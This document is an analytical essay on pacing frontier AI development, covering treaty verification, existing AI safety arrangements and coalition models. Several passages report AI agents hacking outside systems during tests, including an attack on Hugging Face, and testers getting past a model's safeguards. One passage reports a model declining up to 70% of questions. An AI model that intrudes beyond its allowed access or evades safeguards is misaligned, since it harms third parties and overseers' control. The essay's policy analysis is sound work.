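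Nuclear safeguards have a better record. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, and no country built a nuclear weapon while under inspection. But Iraq, a member, hid much of its nuclear programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

American-Soviet arms limits had only two parties, so each knew whom to watch. Punishing a violation was harder because doing so could end the agreement. NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States did act in 2019, when it left a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of breaking it, but leaving also freed Russia from the treaty's limits.

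The two countries may also have had motives other than safety. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Other countries might suspect the same of an AI agreement between the United States and China.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty without inspections may do little to restrain its members. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little more of it. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other members could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

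*Our WMD treaties are working* nevertheless counts the convention among the agreements that have helped curb the spread and use of such weapons. The convention may have strengthened the taboo against biological weapons, but many armies also consider them unreliable, so the selection problem applies here too.

The Montreal Protocol is often called the most successful environmental treaty, and its members have phased out about 98% of ozone-destroying substances. Downs and colleagues considered it shallow. They cite research finding that countries were already prepared to make the early cuts, and add that most of these cuts came before ratification. That is a fair criticism of the first version, which required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals. After companies had developed substitutes, members agreed to phase these chemicals out completely.

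The protocol also had more enforcement than Downs and colleagues' description suggests, since members could not buy the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. Scientists could check members' compliance without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

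### When inspection is itself a threat

States have often refused inspections that could expose hidden cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who can catch a cheat may also learn how to defeat the country they inspect. For example, inspectors checking a military base for banned missiles can learn how to attack it.

Monitoring under an agreement must therefore be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states can't make a deal.

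In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that secretly builds a weapon has a chance *q* of succeeding in each period. If it hasn't succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability *d*. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the state keeps the agreement if

[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)] × *R* ≥ *q* × *G* − *K*,

where *R* is the reward it loses if its rival finds out, *G* is what it gains from the weapon compared with being punished, and *K* is the cost of the attempt. The left side includes *q* because a state that succeeds reveals its new weapon and loses the reward too.

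Suppose *R* is 10, *G* is 20, *K* is 1, and satellites detect 20% of secret attempts. Inspectors could detect more, but if they raised detection above 40%, they would learn enough to make an attack worthwhile. The result depends on how quickly a secret programme can succeed.

| Chance of success per period | Detection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | Satellites are enough |
| 30% | 29% | The state can safely admit the inspectors it needs |
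| 40% | 50% | No agreement is possible |

Coe and Vaynman find examples of all three results. Similar talks failed in 1964, but satellites later made SALT I possible because they could count fixed missile silos.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles were small and carried on mobile launchers. The American government first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for less access. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

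Weapons inspections in Iraq are an example of failure. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it could have helped an assassin. American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

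Monitoring from a distance can miss violations, as it did with the limits on warships between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman think spies and newspapers were enough to enforce the limits, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. But Downs and colleagues describe many violations. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Observers could count the ships more easily than they could tell how powerful each one was.

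Coe and Vaynman's account covers arms races that made up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because they chose the cases and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. They reply that politicians who oppose inspections often do so because of the security risk. They suggest that a neutral inspector could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust the inspector to keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why that trust is hard to earn.

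### Where AI resembles these cases

Large data centres are hard to hide, like the plants that produce uranium and plutonium for bombs. Advanced chips have few suppliers, as ozone-destroying chemicals did in the early market, when those producers could track most of what they sold.

The same data centre can train a dangerous model or run an online shop. Negotiators faced a similar problem with aircraft in the 1920s. They couldn't reliably tell civilian factories from military ones, and they never agreed on limits. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military AI are often identical and used side by side, so checking one would expose the other.

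Software and research ideas are more like biological weapons, because a small team can develop them where satellites can't see. A developer that found a better training method could train a stronger model on the same number of chips, much as a navy could make its ships more powerful without building more of them. A limit on computing power alone would therefore become weaker as methods improved.

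Finished models are even harder to control, because a developer can delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a few hard drives. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a plant's records, but they have no similar way to count copies of a file. So rivals have a better chance of limiting the training of new models than of removing existing ones.

The Montreal Protocol is a weaker guide to AI than its success suggests. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, but AI developers have no safer product that offers everything a more capable model would. A slowdown would also require developers to give up more than the protocol's early cuts required of chemical companies, so it would probably need more enforcement. Developers could easily keep a promise to run tests they all already run, but it would change little.

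Inspecting a data centre could also be riskier than inspecting a missile factory. The same building may hold the model itself, the methods used to train it, customers' data and military work. An inspector could learn how to copy the model or sabotage the site. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller similarly argues that openness may calm a rival's suspicions but also help it attack. If governments relied on the threat of sabotage to deter one another, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, each inspection could help them choose targets. Inspections could reduce this risk by revealing only whether a developer has stayed within a limit, as the sensor at the missile factory suggests.

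AI may differ most from the successful cases in its speed. Navies had years to notice a new battleship, but AI can improve greatly in a few months. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the sooner cheating can succeed, the closer the monitoring must be, and closer monitoring exposes more secrets. If inspectors came only once a year, a rival could close a 93-day gap long before their next visit.

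## Cooperation among AI companies and governments so far

AI companies and governments have mostly agreed to exchange information, which leaves each of them free to build what it chooses. Many arms treaties, by contrast, limited something that satellites or inspectors could count.

Exchanging information can still reduce risk, by helping developers learn of faults or governments learn how dangerous a race is. But an agreement restrains a developer only if the developer has to give up something it would otherwise do, such as releasing a model on time.

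| Arrangement | What the parties agreed to do | Who checks | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-tests, 2025 | Test each other's released models and publish the results | The two companies | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Warn other members about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The members | Nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up four layers of controls and audits in each company | Each company's auditor and board | No set level of capability or speed |
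| Safety institutes' joint tests, from 2024 | Test the same models and compare methods | The institutes | Nothing |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Alert each other to serious incidents | Nobody | Nothing |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Keep people involved in major military decisions | Nobody | Fully autonomous military action |

No company or government has published an estimate of how much any of these arrangements has lowered the risk of a disaster. Disasters are rare, so a direct measurement would be almost impossible. Companies and governments could instead track smaller things, such as how many faults a company fixed after a rival's warning and how long the repairs took.

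### Testing a rival's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its models' external safeguards for the other's tests, so that the results would show how the models themselves behaved.

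Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including simulated ones about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 sometimes agreed too readily with users. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test for made-up facts. They therefore made few errors but were often unhelpful, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong.

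Each company thus saw how its models performed on tests it had not designed, which is the main benefit of pooling tests. But the tests covered only models customers were already using, and OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-5, by the time the results came out. Neither company promised to delay a model if the other found a serious fault, and no outsider checked the work. Each company also knew its own models better than its rival's, so small differences between the scores mean little.

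The companies remained rivals throughout. Shortly before they published, Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of use and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but said it would keep access open for safety tests.

### Warnings among members

The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement covers more companies but is less public. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to misuse a model, and capabilities that could cause great harm.

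Members keep these warnings confidential. This probably makes companies more willing to send them, but outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have sent or whether anyone acted on them. The *FLARE-AI* survey found little evidence of such sharing, which is a reason to doubt that the agreement has changed much.

Companies outside the Forum have no right to a warning. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, was not among the six members. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests. A sharing agreement would have helped little in that case, because OpenAI did not yet know what it had to report.

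### A request for the means to slow down

Later that month, employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. It asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

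Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. They did not promise to slow down, and they did not ask any company to do so immediately.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. This matters in an assurance game, where a developer slows only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. Two executives who each worry in private will both race, but they may behave differently once each has seen the other's signature. The effect is probably small, because an executive gives up much less by signing a letter than by delaying a model. Schulman also wanted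 companies to begin designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

### Restraint by government order

The US government was already restricting individual models. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide it into restricted tiers. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes the government's system for reviewing models before release as "strident, if nominally 'voluntary'".

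These delays restrained companies more clearly than anything they had agreed among themselves. A government order also removes part of the free-rider problem, since a company can't gain customers by ignoring a rule that also applies to its rivals. But the orders had serious weaknesses as a way to pace AI development. They delayed only the release of finished models, so companies could keep training stronger ones. Nolan reports that officials acted with few rules and little transparency, which makes it hard for companies to predict what will trigger a suspension. American orders also can't restrain Chinese developers, who could use the weeks of delay to catch up.

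### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their companies agreed to set up four layers of controls:

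1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

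The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord creates no legal requirements for now, but its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

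The instruction about hacking was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The second and fourth layers could also help with a different failure, in which managers ignore their own staff. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that hears from the safety team directly would be harder to keep uninformed, though its members would still have a duty to a company that earns money by releasing models.

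The accord has a larger gap as a way of ending a race, because its four layers pass information up within each company, from the safety team to the board, but not to rivals. If OpenAI's auditor found that the company had weakened its controls, Anthropic would have no right to be told, so it could not make its own restraint depend on OpenAI's. The accord therefore lacks the quick view of a rival's progress that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It also doesn't name a capability at which a company must stop.

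It is also unclear how much the accord requires companies to change, which Downs and colleagues call an agreement's depth. Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord may have required little change from Anthropic. It could require more from a company with no independent board committee or outside auditor.

The signatories disagreed with the administration about what should follow. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the accord "a start", and Amodei used the same words to reporters. David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled, according to Basu. Stricter standards are most likely to emerge from the regular meetings, but competitors would discuss there what each may release, which is the kind of conversation that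 worries antitrust lawyers.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also restrain itself through its safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards they require. The leading companies have made some of the promises in these frameworks conditional on what their rivals do.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 framework had a similar clause. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, but it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Google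 DeepMind's February 2025 framework says one company's precautions are much less valuable to society if others don't adopt them.

The reasoning behind the clauses is that a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. Suppose one company's unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a biological attack, and a second raises it to 11%, because most people who would misuse the second can already use the first. The second company can fairly say that it adds only one percentage point, but if three more companies reason the same way, the chance reaches 14%. The larger problem comes later, when the government would have to persuade or compel five companies, rather than one, to restore their safeguards in order to remove the whole risk.

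Such a clause could also discourage carelessness. A company can't expect to keep an advantage by relaxing its safeguards first if it knows its rivals will relax theirs in reply. This threat sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it deters only a company that would rather have everyone careful than everyone careless. A company that doubts the danger would welcome its rivals dropping their safeguards, or at least would not mind.

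In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise from its 2023 framework to pause training, whatever other companies did, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. Anthropic also gave other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities and the lack of government action. Still, Kaplan cited competition as a reason for dropping a safety promise, which is more direct evidence of a race than any of the small-stakes experiments. Five months later, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

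OpenAI still pledges to stop development at the risk level it calls "critical" until it has better controls, but it decides for itself when that level has been reached. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached it, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July. It did deactivate the research model involved and restrict access to it. Outsiders have little reason to rely on the pledge, because OpenAI would lose money by deciding that it applies.

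### Whether good practice spreads

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or public trust. They can also adopt safety methods that the first company publishes. Amodei stresses that a "Race to the Top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

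Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When people chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, those companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice. Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This is plausible because a small number of researchers can choose among the leading companies, and many of them care about safety. But it is Amodei's own recollection, and he is the chief executive of a company that benefits from the argument. He doesn't name the practices or say how many rivals adopted them, and a company may become "much more interested" in a practice without spending anything on it.

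The history of safety frameworks gives the claim some outside support. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such documents, so competition was not the only cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The conditional clauses also appeared in several companies' frameworks, so the exceptions that weaken a practice may spread along with it.

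Whether companies copy a safety practice probably depends most on its cost. Suppose that a reputation for safety brings a company staff and customers worth $100 million a year. That would justify copying a rival's $20 million testing programme, but not a three-month delay that would cost $1 billion. Competition for staff should therefore spread published tests, risk reports and outside evaluators more readily than slower development. The change to Anthropic's framework fits this pattern.

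Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that commercial pressure for a race to the bottom is "very real". The strategy also has an internal tension, because a company has more influence over others if it leads the field, but staying in the lead speeds up the race it wants to make safer. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the approach, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. Testing this would require estimating how fast and how carefully the other companies would have worked without Anthropic, and nobody has a good way to do that. By late 2026 Amodei was also asking for legislation to pace development, which suggests that good examples had not been enough.

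### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have cooperated on measurement. They have been more open than the companies but have had less access to the companies' newest models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The American testers used publicly known methods to get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic was already selling the model when the institutes published their results. The tests were voluntary, and neither institute could have stopped a release.

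In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of institutes, which has also run joint exercises. In the first, institutes from several countries tested the same openly available Llama model and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks and their tendency to leak private information.

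The exercises reduce risk only indirectly. A future agreement might ban companies from releasing any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Such a rule would be useless if a British test found that a model had the ability and a Japanese test found that it did not. The network can help prevent such disputes among its members. China is not a member, so the two countries with the most capable models have no shared way to settle what a model can do.

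### From Beijing to the incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI between the United States and China in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Relations over AI then worsened. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless.

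Twelve days later, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the talks. This made agreement easier, because those controls are the measure that most directly limits China's progress.

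Trump and Xi agreed to the idea in Washington later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue would include another exchange by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and the November date, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises.

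The clearest benefit of the channel could be a lower risk of conflict between states. Suppose that American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company. China might take this for an attack by the US government and strike back. A quick warning would give China another explanation. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning would be more convincing if it came with evidence, such as records of the test. Sharing those records, however, might reveal what the model can do and how its developer works.

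Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, because the channel is based on weaknesses they share. Sun thought named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis.

Earlier lines of communication between the United States and China often failed when they were needed. In two crises, the governments had ways to talk, but one side did not want to use them. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

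Another problem with an AI channel is that governments don't run most of the systems, so a company has to notice an incident and tell its government before the government can warn anyone. In the Hugging Face case, a warning through the channel would have come at least a week late. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. Lim and Kok also list the lack of private-sector involvement among the plan's weaknesses.

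### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that after the September summit it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to say about them. In a speech on November 10, Bessent gave the next meeting a broader agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

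Two days before the leaders met, neither government had published the thresholds for an alert or said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The clearest result was an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

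Unlike the incident channel, the understanding is a form of restraint, but it is weak. Bessent did not define a "major" action or describe any way to check compliance. Checking would be difficult, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software change can remove the need for approval. The understanding also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not slow the development of a more capable model or help a company keep control of one.

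Bessent did not mention an alert threshold or an exchange of testing methods in his account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim is doubtful, or at least very vague, since the report did not specify the guardrails and Bessent did not list them among the results. On the same day, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

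Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies.

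### Britain's proposed compact

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

No country had yet agreed to the compact's terms, so there was nothing to check or measure. Disclosure may be the compact's most useful part, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, while the network of safety institutes includes only the United States. A duty to disclose incidents could also make governments decide which incidents count, which the United States and China had not publicly done for their own channel. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because a country that accepted them would have to let outsiders examine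 its companies' models. Trump had also rejected global rules less than two weeks before Burnham's speech.

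## Who must join a coalition and what keeps members in

Britain wants to negotiate the Manchester Compact through the G20, although most G20 countries have no company near the frontier. Including them makes an agreement harder to reach and may do little for safety, but an agreement may be useless if it leaves out a country that could soon build the most capable system.

No court or police force can make a country join a treaty or stay in it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from this problem. A self-enforcing agreement is one that members keep because leaving would make them worse off. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

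### Ten states and a stable coalition of four

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, uses a simple model. Suppose ten states can each hold back from something dangerous. A state that holds back gives up 3.5, and every state, including itself, gains 1. No state will hold back alone, since it would give up 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

States outside a treaty never hold back, while members decide together and hold back only if it benefits them as a group.

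| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | No outsiders | 9 |

Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by holding back, so they don't. With a fourth member, each gets 0.5, so holding back is worthwhile. If one of the four left, the other three would stop holding back and it would get 0, so it stays. A fifth member would leave, because the other four would still hold back and it would get 4 instead of 1.5. For the same reason, no outsider joins the four. In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 3.5 here.

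The four members do worse than the six outsiders, so every state would rather be an outsider. Together the ten states gain 26, compared with 65 under full cooperation.

Barrett also found that coalitions are smallest when states have the most to gain from cooperating. If each state lost only 1.5 by holding back, full cooperation would gain the ten states 85 in total, but the stable coalition would have two members and the total gain would be 17. If each state lost 9.5, all ten would join, for a total gain of only 5. A threat to abandon the treaty when a member leaves is believable only if the remaining members would barely benefit from keeping it.

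Later economists found ways to hold larger coalitions together. Karp (2018) describes models in which a departure leads to a long and damaging delay before states agree again, or in which members can bind themselves for a fixed number of years. Sakamoto and Traeger (2022), in *Self-enforcing stable sets*, found that coalitions can achieve much more if states consider how others will respond to a departure. But these results depend on what states expect to happen after someone leaves. If one of the ten left, the other nine could still get 5.5 each by continuing to cooperate, so they would be tempted to forgive the departure.

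Barrett argues that a treaty that can stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. The argument assumes that members can see what the others do. A developer that trains a model in secret may keep the benefits of membership for months, so an AI coalition also needs inspections.

### When one outsider is enough

In the ten-state example, every state's restraint adds the same benefit, but this may not be true of AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable system, so a single outsider at the frontier can cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

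Suppose only three of the ten states can build frontier AI. If all three hold back, each of the ten states gains 10. If any of the three continues, nobody gains anything. Holding back still reduces a state's payoff by 3.5, so the three frontier states each get 6.5 from an agreement. None of them can free-ride, because the benefit disappears as soon as one leaves. The other seven don't need to join, since their restraint makes no difference.

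This is more encouraging than Barrett's result, but a frontier state may still leave if it thinks that having the strongest system to itself is worth more than 6.5, or that the danger is small. The coalition therefore needs members that agree about the risk and don't expect a decisive strategic advantage, which may be harder to arrange than a fair division of costs.

The argument also applies better to loss of control than to misuse. A model that can help a terrorist make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a stronger model exists elsewhere. A developer a few months behind the frontier will have such a model a few months after the leaders do, and if it publishes the weights, a later agreement can't undo the release. A coalition against misuse therefore needs more members than one against loss of control.

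### How far behind the followers are

The longer some developers slow down, the more of the others can reach the frontier. Raschka's 93-day gap for downloadable models is at the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the gap for such models averaged four months over the early part of the year. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, Dan Wang put the leading American companies six to nine months ahead of the Chinese ones.

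Some of the difference comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make a follower look closer than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, though a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

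The gap may also grow. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation could produce a gap of up to nine months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

All these figures describe a race at full speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that a coalition should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It separates the progress China makes with its own chips, talent and data from the progress it owes to the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models.

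Suppose, for example, that American companies slow to half speed and Chinese companies are three months behind. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, it continues at full speed and Chinese companies catch up in six months. If half of it depends on American progress and slows in proportion, they advance at three quarters of full speed and catch up in a year. With a starting gap of nine months, catching up would take 18 months in the first case and three years in the second. Nobody has measured this dependence well enough to choose between these figures.

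### Who controls the chips

Access to chips limits how many outsiders could take the lead. In October 2026, Yam News reported Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker.

Ownership is concentrated among companies too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI found that the top frontier developers probably don't use most of the world's AI computing power. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google slowed down, a company such as Meta could use its own chips to overtake them, or a cloud company could rent chips to someone else who wanted to overtake them.

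The three leading American companies might be enough for a slowdown of a few weeks. A slowdown of several months would also need Meta, SpaceXAI and the large cloud companies. A slowdown longer than China's lag behind the United States would also need the leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and in practice the Chinese government.

The list of necessary members would keep growing as computing became cheaper. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the computing power needed to train today's best model could train one in just under four years. If better methods also cut the computing power required by a factor of three each year, it would need only two years. A coalition that stopped advancing at today's level would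 therefore have to recruit this developer within two years. If the members kept advancing slowly, the developer would take longer to catch up, but it could still build anything that is dangerous today.

### What can keep members in

In the ten-state example, a member of any coalition larger than four gains 2.5 by leaving. It no longer gives up 3.5 through restraint, and it loses only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint. To keep all ten states in, a treaty would have to raise the payoff of membership or lower the payoff of leaving by at least 2.5.

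A minimum-membership clause is meant to do this without spending anything. Suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten states join. A state that refuses then gets 0 instead of 6.5, so each has a reason to sign. But a state that expects the other nine to drop the clause and go ahead will still refuse. The clause is more believable in the example with three frontier states, because two of them would gain nothing by going ahead without the third. Barrett notes that most treaties attract more members than their clauses require, so the clauses may serve mainly to assure early signers that others will follow.

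The windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits, can have the same condition. In the version Bova and colleagues studied, no promise is binding until every competitor has signed. Their formulas show why companies might agree. In an example with two companies, their enmity is 0.8, their capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a certain win is worth 1.

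| | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 59% | 0.25 |
| Both promise half the prize to causes they like fairly well | 38% | 0.43 |

Although the winner gives away half the prize, each company expects to do better because a disaster becomes less likely and the loser cares about the same causes. Bova and colleagues also found that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, the opposite of Barrett's result. The promise binds nobody until all have signed, so a free rider has no coalition to exploit.

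The figures in the table are averages over all possible positions in the race. A company already far enough ahead to take full precautions would get 1 without the clause and 0.9 with it, so it would refuse to sign. Companies should therefore sign before anyone gains a long lead. The clause also suits companies better than governments, which may want military power that they can't give away.

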